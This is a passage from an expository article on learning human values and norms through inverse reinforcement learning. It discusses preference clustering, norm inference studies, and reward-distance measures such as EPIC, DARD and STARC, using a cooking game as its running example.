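The large comfort cluster is also doubtful. The researchers defined one journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 percent of comparisons where neither journey was better on both counts, they let the algorithm determine what comfort meant. They suggest that this freedom explains why the single weighting put nearly all its weight on comfort. The comfort cluster may be large for the same reason, in which case its label covers preferences that have little to do with comfort.

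The data did not determine the number of clusters either. The algorithm always used as many as the researchers allowed, from two to twelve. The researchers' own ratio was best with two clusters, but they preferred three because two hardly improved on one.

A comparison model, a neural network that learned a single reward for all 388 travellers without reference to values, matched 96.4 percent of their choices, far more than the three clusters did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. But each traveller in this survey compared different pairs of journeys, so two people with opposite tastes never gave conflicting answers about the same pair. A flexible network could therefore fit both by valuing their journeys differently. The network's coherence was only about 0.5, so it was little use for judging which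 journey was faster, cheaper or more comfortable.

A pooled reward that fits almost every choice is therefore weak evidence that people want the same thing. The cooking game is a better test of this because everyone played in the same kitchen and faced many of the same situations.

### Good agreement and useless behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from single choices, such as choosing a train journey, to sequences of actions, such as cooking. It tests the approach on simulated agents whose true rewards are known. The agents compare recorded sequences, and the program learns the grounding, the clusters and a policy for each cluster.

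In the first simulation, 15 firefighters weigh professionalism against saving lives no matter what. There are five different weightings, each shared by three agents. In the second, 28 agents drive to a destination and weigh getting there against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride, with 14 different weightings. All the agents in each simulation agree on what the values mean.

The researchers compared three methods. The 2025 algorithm learned its rewards from a fixed set of comparisons, and a standard reinforcement learning program then found the policies. PbMORL, an existing method, learned a reward for each value but formed no clusters, so the researchers assigned agents to weightings afterwards. The new method, SVSL-P, started with the fixed set and then kept collecting agents' comparisons of sequences that its own policies produced.

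The researchers scored the policies by hypervolume, where larger is better. With two values, hypervolume is the area covered, measured from a chosen reference point, when each policy's total on one value is plotted against its total on the other. The table gives averages over ten runs, using only the policies of the final clusters.

| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: hypervolume | Cars: representativeness | Cars: hypervolume |
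|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the true rewards | – | 40.5 | – | 1.23 |
| 2025 algorithm | 0.915 | 0 | 0.771 | 0.48 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 31.4 | 0.890 | 1.19 |
| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 38.8 | 0.908 | 1.18 |

In the firefighter simulation, the 2025 algorithm matched 91.5 percent of the agents' preferences in comparisons it had not seen, almost as many as PbMORL. But its policies had a hypervolume of zero in all ten runs, meaning that no policy scored above zero on both values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call them "incompetent policies" and explain that the learned rewards did not generalise to the environment.

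A reward can rank recorded sequences well and still fail in this way, because a program that maximises it also searches sequences nobody has recorded. Suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives a few points for preparing equipment that is already prepared. Firefighters seldom do this in ordinary rescues, so the mistake hardly affects comparisons between them. But a program that can act for 50 steps may spend all of them preparing equipment while the building burns. SVSL-P would show such a sequence to the agents, who would reject it.

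When used to test the cooking-game agents, the Sharing Ratio has the same weakness. A learned reward could have a plausible ratio on the participants' paths and still produce absurd behaviour elsewhere in the kitchen.

SVSL-P did well on both measures but did not recover the groups exactly. It found four clusters of firefighters in eight runs and five in the other two, and between four and six clusters of drivers. The two most similar clusters of firefighters disagreed on only about 5 percent of comparisons, and sometimes two clusters led to the same policy. Different weightings may produce nearly the same preferences in this environment, so four clusters could be a reasonable summary of five.

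The method also requires many comparisons from each agent. With the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list, each simulated firefighter compares about 88,000 pairs of sequences, judging every pair on both values and overall. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need about 240 hours. The researchers say real applications will require fewer questions.

### Why ask for comparisons?

These results on clusters all come from stated comparisons, so they are not direct evidence that IRL can find the types in a group from observed behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider demonstrations alone "risky" for learning values. A reward learned from them may distinguish the best behaviour from everything else but fail to rank the alternatives.

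Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who always chooses action a over b and c. Any reward that ranks a first explains the behaviour, whether the agent prefers b to c or c to b. The ranking of b and c matters when a is unavailable. For example, watching a cook who always puts onions in their own pot doesn't show whether they would give the onions to the other cook or leave them on the floor if their stove broke.

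The problem is less severe when people choose noisily, or when the meaning of each value is already known and only the weights have to be learned. In the study of individual firefighters, weights learned from the agents' noisy policies correctly ranked more than 99 percent of random pairs of sequences, but the meanings of the two values had already come from comparisons.

A practical compromise for the cooking game would be to learn from the recordings and also ask participants a few questions. They could watch two short clips and choose the one that was more helpful to the other cook, then the one they would rather have played. The first answer would help establish what counts as helping, and the second how much helping matters to them. Because people may claim to be more generous than they are, researchers would need to check the second answer against their play.

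### Which behaviour is typical?

Oliveira and colleagues describe what their agents learn both as a group's average behaviour and as "culturally-typical" behaviour. Average and typical behaviour are the same in the uniform kitchen but not in the mixed one.

The mean is enough to predict how many onions will cross the counter in the current layout. But it is a poor basis for an agent meant to act like a member of the group, and the pooled reward behind it may fail when the layout changes.

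The most common type at least describes real people. In the mixed kitchen, however, an agent modelled on it never shares, so it doesn't reflect the cooks who do. Using the most common type can also hide a difference between two groups. If 20 percent of one group and 30 percent of another are generous, the most common type in both is the cook who keeps everything.

A set of types, with the proportion of members in each, best describes what is typical of a group. It preserves the average, describes actual members and gives better predictions when costs change. But the types depend partly on the analyst's choices, such as the use of three clusters in the rail study. If altruism varies smoothly across a group, any boundary between types is arbitrary, and a distribution of λ would describe the group more faithfully than a list of types.

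A list or a distribution doesn't determine how an agent should act. An agent that works for one person should try to learn that person's preferences, using the group only as a starting point. An agent that stands in for an unknown member could pick a type at random and keep it for the whole round. Over many rounds this would reproduce the mixed kitchen, whereas picking again for every onion would reproduce the uniform one. The other cook would notice the difference, because an agent that keeps one type per round gives them everything in some rounds and nothing in most.

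Dividing participants into types would also change the description of the difference between the Latino and White participants. Both groups may contain the same types of cook in different proportions, or one may contain a type that the other lacks. One pooled reward function per group cannot show which is true. A first step would be to fit one set of types to all 300 participants and compare the proportions in each group, which would need only the recordings Oliveira and colleagues already have.

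## Is the learned reward a norm, or only a description of what people did?

Even if researchers identified every type of cook in a group and estimated each type's altruism weight correctly, they might not know why the cooks share or what would make them stop. A cook may hand over an onion out of habit, out of concern for the other cook, to avoid a scolding, or because sharing is the rule in that kitchen. Only the last is a social norm, but all four can produce the same recordings.

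### Four reasons to pass an onion

In 2006 the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri published an influential account of norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations of others. A review of her later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, while normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A cook who follows a norm of sharing prefers to share if he believes that enough others share and that enough of them think cooks should.

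Approving of a rule is therefore not enough to make someone follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's behaviour matches their normative beliefs only if they have this conditional preference and also expect others to conform. Bicchieri calls a pattern a descriptive norm when people's preference for following it depends only on what others do, as with a fashion.

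Suppose that sharing an onion costs the giver 2 and brings the other cook 2, and that every cook has a consistency β of 5. A cook with an altruism weight λ of 0.86 values the other's gain at 1.72 and shares a fifth of their onions. A cook with a λ of 0 does the same if breaking the kitchen's rule would feel as bad as losing 1.72, or if keeping the onion would bring a scolding that costs 1.72. IRL would return the same reward for all of them. To separate them, researchers would have to change the circumstances:

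| Why the cook shares | The other cook's stove breaks | The others stop sharing but still scold | Nobody can see who shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other cook | Almost never shares | 20% | 20% |
| Fear of a scolding | 20% | 20% | Almost never shares |
| A norm of sharing | 20% | Almost never shares | 20% |
| Habit | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Real people will not fit the table exactly. A habit fades once it serves no purpose. If a kitchen's rule is to help anyone who can use an onion, norm followers would also stop sharing when the stove broke. Bicchieri's account also allows that some people follow a norm only if others might punish them for breaking it, so those people would also share less if the cooks were hidden.

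Oliveira and colleagues made one change of this kind in Round 2, when half of their participants met a helpful bot. Those participants shared more in Round 3, although a reward learned from Round 1 predicts no increase. The bot's help may have taught them what people do in this game (an empirical expectation) or made them want to return a favour. Letting some participants watch the bot help a third person would have separated the two explanations.

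Oliveira and colleagues write in their introduction that the brain learns "expectation rules about events" as well as the value of behaving in certain ways, but their agents learned only the values.

### Measuring a norm without watching anyone follow it

Economists can measure what a group considers appropriate separately from what its members do. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to read about a choice over how to divide money. Each person rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and could earn $5 or $10 if a rating matched the most common one in the session. The payment gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinion, so the ratings are a fairly direct measure of normative expectations.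 In a 2014 paper with the same main title, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton collected such ratings separately from givers, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found them stable.

Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. In the standard version the decider starts with $10 and the other player with nothing, and the decider may give any amount. In the "bully" version both start with $5, and the decider may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow exactly the same final splits, but people rated some of them differently. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average ratings were:

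| Final split (decider, other player) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking $3 from the other player seemed worse than giving them only $2, although they end up with $2 either way. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more deciders would choose the equal split in the bully version, and that the rest would more often take everything.

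They tested this on 106 other people who played for real money. A few gave away more than half. Among the rest, 17 percent chose the equal split in the standard version and 37 percent in the bully version. Among those who kept more than half, the share who left the other player with nothing rose from 40 to 52 percent.

A reward that depends only on the final amounts, such as one's own money plus λ times the other's, has to predict the same choices in both versions. Krupka and Weber fitted a reward with a second term for the rating:

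value = 0.656 × (own dollars) + 1.858 × (appropriateness rating)

In the standard version this gives 5.07 for keeping everything and 4.90 for the equal split. In the bully version the order reverses, with 4.89 for taking everything and 5.01 for the equal split. The weights imply that the average decider would give up $5.66 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one.

A fixed reward can describe norm-following if one of its features is what people consider appropriate. In the cooking game, the 18 inputs to the reward function describe where things are in the kitchen, and none describes how a typical participant would judge a cook who kept the onion. If that judgement were the same in every kitchen, the network could learn it as part of the value of an onion on the counter. But Krupka and Weber's ratings changed with details as small as who held the money at the start,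 so the judgement may differ between kitchens too.

### When a new option changes the old ones

Krupka and Weber also explained a result that had puzzled economists. In 2007 John List had people divide $5 with a stranger, and let some of them take $1 from the stranger instead. With that option, many took the dollar, far fewer shared equally, and those who still gave something gave less. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar result in 2008.

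The noisy-choice formula cannot produce this pattern with a fixed reward. Adding an option increases the sum that the formula divides by, which lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion. If people had been twice as likely to give $2.50 as $1, they should remain twice as likely. Differences between people do not explain the result either. Those willing to take a stranger's dollar would presumably have given nothing before, so their switch to taking would not make other people's gifts smaller.

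The ratings may explain this. Giving nothing scored −0.75 in the ordinary game but −0.26 when the decider could have taken a dollar. People seem to get some credit for not taking, so they can give less without behaving badly. Similarly, if cooks in the kitchen could steal each other's onions, a cook who left the other's onions alone might feel that was decent enough and share less. An agent with a reward learned in the original kitchen would then overestimate how much people share.

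An option to leave has an even larger effect. In experiments by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, deciders could take $10 and skip the dictator game without the other person learning about the game. Average sharing fell by about half, mostly because a majority left. Krupka and Weber's raters rated leaving at −0.07 and staying but keeping the $10 at −0.82, although the other person gets nothing in both cases.

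The weights on money and appropriateness were not perfectly stable across games. Deciders would give up only $2.67 to act appropriately in List's $5 game, compared with $5.66 in the $10 games, and weights from the larger games predicted too much equal sharing in his. But these amounts are 53 and 57 percent of the money at stake, so people may weigh appropriateness against the share they give up, not the dollar amount. If so, an agent that applied the dollar amount to a choice worth $1,000 would badly underestimate how much people would give up to act appropriately.

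### A flyer on the door

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) separates two motives for giving by using the fact that householders can leave the door shut, whereas people in a laboratory cannot easily avoid being asked to share. People who like to give, whether from concern for the cause or for the pleasure of giving, should be glad to know that a fundraiser is coming, while those who give only because they dislike saying no should try to be out.

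NBER's *Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* describes an experiment in which fundraisers went door to door for two charities, a local children's hospital and an out-of-state charity. Some households first received a doorknob flyer with the time of the visit, and some of the flyers had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 3,166 households without a flyer, 3,432 with a plain flyer and 1,070 with a flyer that had the box.

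In the working-paper version, the flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25 percent, and the flyer with the box reduced giving by 30 percent. Most of the lost donations were under $10. Social pressure was therefore a large part of why people gave small amounts, but much of the giving continued even when people could easily avoid it. In the published paper, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the hospital's fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.80, and refusing the other charity's felt as bad as losing $1.40.

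Suppose a householder gets $2 worth of satisfaction from giving $5 to the hospital. Giving leaves them $3 worse off than being out, and refusing leaves them $3.80 worse off, so they give, although they would rather have been out. An analyst with recordings of conversations at the door can infer only that the householder prefers giving to refusing by $0.80. If the analyst sets the value of refusing at zero, as seems natural, the learned reward for giving is positive, and an agent acting for the householder would seek out fundraisers. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the campaigns made potential donors worse off on average.

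The experiment shows that pressure matters, but not what kind. A householder who dreads the fundraiser's disappointment and one who follows a norm of giving when asked may both avoid answering the door. To tell these motives apart, researchers could change what householders believe about their neighbours' donations while leaving the fundraiser's behaviour the same.

The cooking game could include a similar test of avoidance. The bot calls for help at the shared counter, so cooks who share only under pressure might take a longer route to avoid it. Oliveira and colleagues could look for such detours in kitchens with a second route to the pot.

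### Whom people share with

Expectations also depend on how people understand a situation and their relationship to the others in it. Maasai men played the Trust Game differently when the anthropologist Lee Cronk linked it to a local gift-giving tradition, so altruism alone cannot have guided them. They presumably learned from the description which rules applied.

*Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar effect of relative status in six experiments with 599 US adults. In the first, participants read about everyday favours, such as one person buying coffee for another, and rated on a seven-point scale what the two would expect next time. When the relationship was equal, participants thought the other person was slightly more likely to pay (4.75) than the same person was to pay again (4.49). When one person had more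 power or status, participants thought the same person was much more likely to pay again (5.25 against 3.48). In a second experiment, whether the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked person had paid first made no difference.

In the last experiment, participants played for money with simulated partners. A player earned two points for receiving a favour, one for doing a favour, and nothing if both players chose the same role. Chen and Saxe told participants only whether the partner had higher, lower or equal status. According to the fitted model, participants kept the same roles after a successful first round about 76 percent of the time with a lower-status partner, 84 percent with a higher-status partner and 53 percent with an equal.

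The points were the same in all three cases, so a reward based only on points cannot explain the difference. Equals showed only weak reciprocity, since they kept their roles as often as they swapped them. The evidence is clearer for an effect of rank than for turn-taking among equals.

Chen and Saxe's ratings concern what people expect to happen, not what they think should happen. Saxe told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that following precedent is easier than keeping track of whose turn it is, an explanation that doesn't require a norm. The participants also had to imagine visiting a remote society with unknown customs, so they may have been guessing at a rule more than following one of their own.

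These results limit where a learned reward can apply. Participants in the cooking game shared with an anonymous stranger, so an agent trained on their behaviour cannot learn how they would share with a head chef or an apprentice. Adding the other cook's rank as an input would not help unless the recordings included cooks of different ranks.

### Inferring rules instead of rewards

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) infers explicit rules from behaviour. It assumes that the analyst already knows the reward and wants to find out what is forbidden. It uses the maximum entropy model, but gives any path that breaks a constraint a probability of zero.

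Suppose a model using the known reward predicts that a cook will take a clean bowl from the other cook's shelf on 30 percent of trips, because that bowl is closest. If no cook does this in 100 recorded trips, the analyst can try adding a rule against it. The model then divides the 30 percent among the remaining paths, so each becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely, and the 100 recordings together become about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as likely. If the model had predicted the forbidden action on only 1 percent of trips, the rule would make the recordings just 2.7 times as likely. Scobee and Sastry's program adds the rule that most increases the likelihood of the recordings, recalculates, and stops when another rule would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed paths.

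They tested the program on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first used ordinary IRL to learn a reward from people crossing the empty space, then gave the program only the paths people took with the obstacle in place. It found a central obstacle, but missed some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three free squares as blocked.

A similar design would suit the cooking game. Researchers could learn what people want from a kitchen with one cook, then look for rules that appear only when someone else is there. But the method cannot learn a rule that even one recording breaks, and people often break norms. In the cooking game, it would rule out a norm of sharing because participants kept most of their onions. The method also treats every kind of avoidance alike, although people might take the same paths because of a wall, a fear or a taboo.

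The assumption that the reward is known is hard to drop because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Cooks who never touch each other's bowls, for example, may be obeying a rule or may dislike those bowls. Constraint inference methods therefore generally take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the maximum entropy approach one of the most extensively studied, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on it.

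Many norms also concern the order of events, such as "if the other cook calls for help, leave an onion on the counter within ten seconds". A reward based only on the current situation cannot express this norm, because it has no record of the call. Such norms can be written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz have used temporal logic to infer rules from demonstrations.

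Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, come closest to Bicchieri's idea of a norm, though only with simulated agents. Each agent has its own reward, which represents its desires, and subtracts a cost for breaking any rule it believes the group follows:

total reward = own reward − (expected cost of the rules broken)

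The agents live by an orchard and a river. They eat apples, which grow back more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five rules (two prohibitions and three obligations), such as cleaning the river when more than 30 percent is dirty. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible rules. For each one, the newcomer calculates how probable the others' actions would be if they were all following that rule, then adjusts its belief in the rule. If an agent passes up an easy apple, that is evidence of a rule against taking it.

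After 300 steps the newcomer had accepted 83 percent of the real rules, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real. It had learned about four of the five real rules, plus roughly nine that nobody was following. One of the false rules was a ban on moving when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. The rest of the group had never moved in those conditions, but only because they always cleaned the river before it got that dirty. The newcomer also doubted the real rule that farmers must pay the cleaners, because farmers had trouble catching up with a cleaner to pay.

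These mistakes matter for human data because people also avoid things by accident and fail at things they consider obligatory. The newcomer made them even though it had the right list of possible rules and could observe everything. Some of the extra rules it inferred overlapped with real ones, and a better approximation might remove them. But distinguishing a failed attempt from the absence of a rule requires evidence about what people were trying to do.

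Still, separating desires from rules lets the model represent a norm weakening while desires stay the same, which a single reward cannot do. If newcomers join a kitchen and never share, the agents' belief in a rule of sharing falls and they stop following it. In another simulation, where new agents regularly replaced old ones, a prohibition on eating too many apples survived, but the group forgot its obligations.

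These agents, though, follow descriptive norms by Bicchieri's definition. They believe that a rule exists when they expect others to comply with it, and have no beliefs about whether others approve. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out punishment and approval, but suggest adding them both as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to obey it.

### What people do and what they ought to do

A norm is a standard that people can fail to meet. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes norms as standards of correctness, rather than preferences, with a force that people experience as "oughtness". A record of behaviour doesn't label which actions met the norm and which violated it, so an agent that learns from the record will reproduce both.

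Behaviour and approval differed widely in Krupka and Weber's standard game. Of the people who rated it, 83 percent called the equal split very appropriate and 82 percent called keeping everything very inappropriate. Yet of the 52 people who played it, eight chose the equal split and 16 kept everything. An agent that learned to match those players would do what the raters most condemned twice as often as what they most approved of. The raters and players were different people, but both groups included students from the same university, and the players are unlikely to have had the opposite idea of what was appropriate.

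Oliveira and colleagues argue that AI should adapt to different cultures because what is "acceptable or normative" in one may not be acceptable in another. Their recordings contain no judgements of what is acceptable. The Latino participants may have shared more because they approve of sharing more. It is equally possible that both groups agreed a well-placed cook should help, and differed only in how often they did. Having participants rate the possible actions, as Krupka and Weber did, would help decide between these explanations.

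Ratings would not show what an agent ought to do, either. A group's approval is another fact about the group, and philosophers since David Hume have objected to deriving an "ought" from such facts alone. Groups can adopt pointless or harmful rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started a simulation with no rules, the agents came to agree on several, many of which did nothing useful. Each agent complied because it believed the others were complying.

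The best defence of a learned reward is that it can be useful as a description even if it isn't a norm. Someone designing a kitchen needs to know how many onions people will pass across the counter, whether or not they should pass that many. A robot working beside people needs to predict what they will do, including when they behave badly. A model of the group's typical behaviour suits these purposes, provided it is labelled as one, with details of the people, the layout and the kind of partner it was learned from. The data don't support calling the same model the group's values.

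This defence works better for a model that predicts than for an agent that acts. An agent that maximises the learned reward turns the description into a goal, and the people around it observe its behaviour. Suppose most cooks in a kitchen would share if they thought others did, but after a few bad shifts they expect little sharing. An agent trained on those shifts will keep its onions, which confirms the cooks' expectations and gives them another reason not to share. An accurate label on the model would not prevent this, because the cooks see only what the agent does.

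## How is a learned reward compared with a known true one?

In a simulation of the cooking game, researchers write the cooks' reward function themselves, so they can check whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers it. They can't do this with human participants, because they can't directly observe how much one cook cared about the other. Even in a simulation, they need a way to measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, and subtracting one from the other can give the wrong answer.

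### Why subtraction misleads

A learned reward with large numerical errors can lead to better behaviour than one with small errors. Suppose a cook's true reward is 1.1 for keeping an onion and 1 for sharing it. One program learns 110 for keeping and 100 for sharing. These values are off by about 100, but an agent that maximises them still keeps its onions, as it should. Another program learns 1 for keeping and 1.1 for sharing. These values are off by only 0.1, but an agent that maximises them shares all its onions.

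*STARC* (Skalse and colleagues) makes the same point in general terms. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. A very small reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping can also change a reward's values by any amount without changing the best policy.

Researchers often measure regret instead, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. They train an agent on the learned reward and add up the true reward it collects. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this is slow, and that a poor result may come from failed training instead of a bad reward. A good result also applies only to the environment where the agent acted. In one of their small grid worlds, two rewards led to the same route past a cliff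 as long as the agent never slipped. On slippery ground, one of them led to a safer route with less reward along the way.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the reward functions directly, without training an agent. They called their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes shaping, by replacing the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a with

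C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over random situations S and S′ and a random action A. Suppose shaping has given the situation "onion on the counter" a potential of 4. A move that puts an onion there gains an extra 4γ, and every move that starts from there loses 4. The term γR(s′, A, S′) includes that loss multiplied by γ, which cancels the extra 4γ. The other terms cancel the rest of the shaping in the same way.

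EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves. The correlation ignores scale, since multiplying either reward by a positive number leaves it unchanged. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC does not need the environment's transition rule, but it does need a sample of moves, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They proved that the regret is at most

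16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the sample covers the moves that matter. If an agent following either reward's best policy has a 20 percent chance of making some move at a given moment, and that move is 0.1 percent of the sample, K is at least 200. If the sample leaves the move out altogether, there is no guarantee.

Under the bound, regret approaches zero as the distance does, but the bound is loose at ordinary distances. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.95. Total discounted reward then lies between −20 and 20, so regret cannot exceed 40. Even with K at 1, its lowest possible value, an EPIC distance of 0.1 guarantees only that regret is below about 32.

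### Impossible moves and DARD

EPIC averages rewards over random moves, including some that cannot happen, such as an onion jumping from the store into the other cook's pot. A hand-written reward function may give sensible values for such moves, but a learned one has not been trained on anything like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem using a reward that was correct for every possible move and random for impossible ones. In a simulation with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64, although an agent trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

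Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves it averages over:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a situation the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. A few impossible moves remain, because S″ may be unreachable from S′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

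Wulfe and colleagues compared the EPIC and DARD distances on a simulated robot arm, using one reward learned from numerical labels and another learned from comparisons between pairs of recordings. EPIC placed the reward from comparisons closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), but an agent trained on it earned only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for one trained on the reward from labels. DARD ranked the rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels, but the small gap between them barely indicated how much the agents' results differed.

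DARD needs a good model of the environment, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it. They also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all have similar rewards, because noise then dominates the comparison. This could be a problem in the cooking game, where most moves take a cook one square across the floor.

### STARC and the link to regret

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances. One of its standardising formulas is

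C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the total reward expected from situation s onwards under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. E averages over the situations that may follow the action. The result measures how much better the action is than what the fixed policy would have done. For a cook holding an onion, it compares walking to the counter with moving at random.

The calculation then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. It needs the discount factor and the ability to sample moves from the environment, but not an explicit transition rule.

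Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically in that environment. They also proved bounds in both directions. Suppose the learned reward rates a new policy at least as highly as an old one. Switching to the new policy then loses at most

U × (best true total − worst true total) × distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. A similar formula with a smaller constant gives a loss that some such switch must reach. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to how much reward is at stake.

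EPIC lacks both guarantees in this form. Its bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be enormous even when the agent's choices hardly affect the total. Suppose that after every move a cook receives a reward of 100 if a customer arrives and −100 if not, and that the two outcomes are equally likely whatever the cook does. One reward function adds 1 for sharing an onion and subtracts 1 for keeping it, and another does the reverse. If sharing and keeping are equally common in the sample, the EPIC distance is about 0.01 because the customer rewards dominate the correlation, yet the two functions reward opposite behaviour. STARC averages over customer arrivals first, so it measures the two reward functions as opposites.

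Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large EPIC distance does not always mean high regret. Gleave and colleagues had already accepted that no reward distance could provide a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because no policy is better than another in an environment where the next situation is random whatever an agent does. STARC provides a lower bound by measuring distance in one specified environment, so researchers would need to recalculate the distance for a rearranged kitchen.

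Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards, which they generated in random environments with 32 situations and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. It was 0.856 for the STARC distance based on the formula above, and 0.873 when that distance used absolute differences instead of squared ones. This is a clear improvement, but random environments have little of a kitchen's structure.

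Estimates from samples can also be far from the exact distance. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have scored 0, and 1.71 for the reversed reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated figures to noise and argue that the ranking is still useful, but a researcher could learn very little from a single estimate of 0.90.

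### Comparing rewards from limited recordings

Recordings of real behaviour contain only a small fraction of the moves that EPIC averages over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect of missing moves in a world with eight situations, using rewards that differed only by shaping. Standardising should give a particular move the same value under each of these rewards, and it did when every move was available. The values had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the moves were missing and 7.36 when 77 percent were missing.

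Nyanhongo and colleagues' own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), cancels more of the shaping by adding further averages over moves that are likely to be in the recordings. Like EPIC, it has an upper bound on regret. They object that calculating STARC's values can take about as much work as training an agent, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that work.

They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recordings. They learned several rewards from separate recordings of each agent, then labelled new rewards by their nearest neighbours. For maximum entropy rewards in a grid world, this identified the right agent 57.5 percent of the time with EPIC, 57.4 percent with a plain correlation, 68.9 percent with DARD and 70.0 percent with SRRD.

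The same design would suit the cooking game. Oliveira and colleagues could divide each cultural group into several random subsets, learn a reward from each subset, and see whether each reward's nearest neighbours usually came from the same group. If they did not, the difference between the Latino-trained and White-trained agents could easily be noise.

### A shaping test for the Sharing Ratio

The Sharing Ratio compares two paths under one reward, so it is not a distance between rewards. A measure of altruism should still give the same score to two rewards that always lead to the same choices, but a toy case shows that a ratio of this type may score them differently.

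Suppose a sharing path and a cooking path each take four steps. Sharing gives a reward of 0.5 at each step, and cooking gives 1. Scaling all eight rewards to run from 0 to 1 turns the 0.5s into 0s and leaves the 1s unchanged, so the ratio is 0. Now add 4 to the first step of both paths. Both start just after the cook has picked up an onion, so this is potential shaping, with a potential of −4 for the starting situation and 0 elsewhere. The total reward for cooking is still 2 higher than for sharing, so the choice between them is unchanged.

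| | Sharing path | Cooking path | Sharing Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| After scaling | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Shaped rewards | 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | |
| After scaling | 0.89, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.67 |

If the added amount is k, the ratio is k/(k + 2), so shaping can produce any value from 0 to almost 1. Two groups with identical preferences could have very different ratios. Leaving out the scaling would not fix this, since the ratio would still rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

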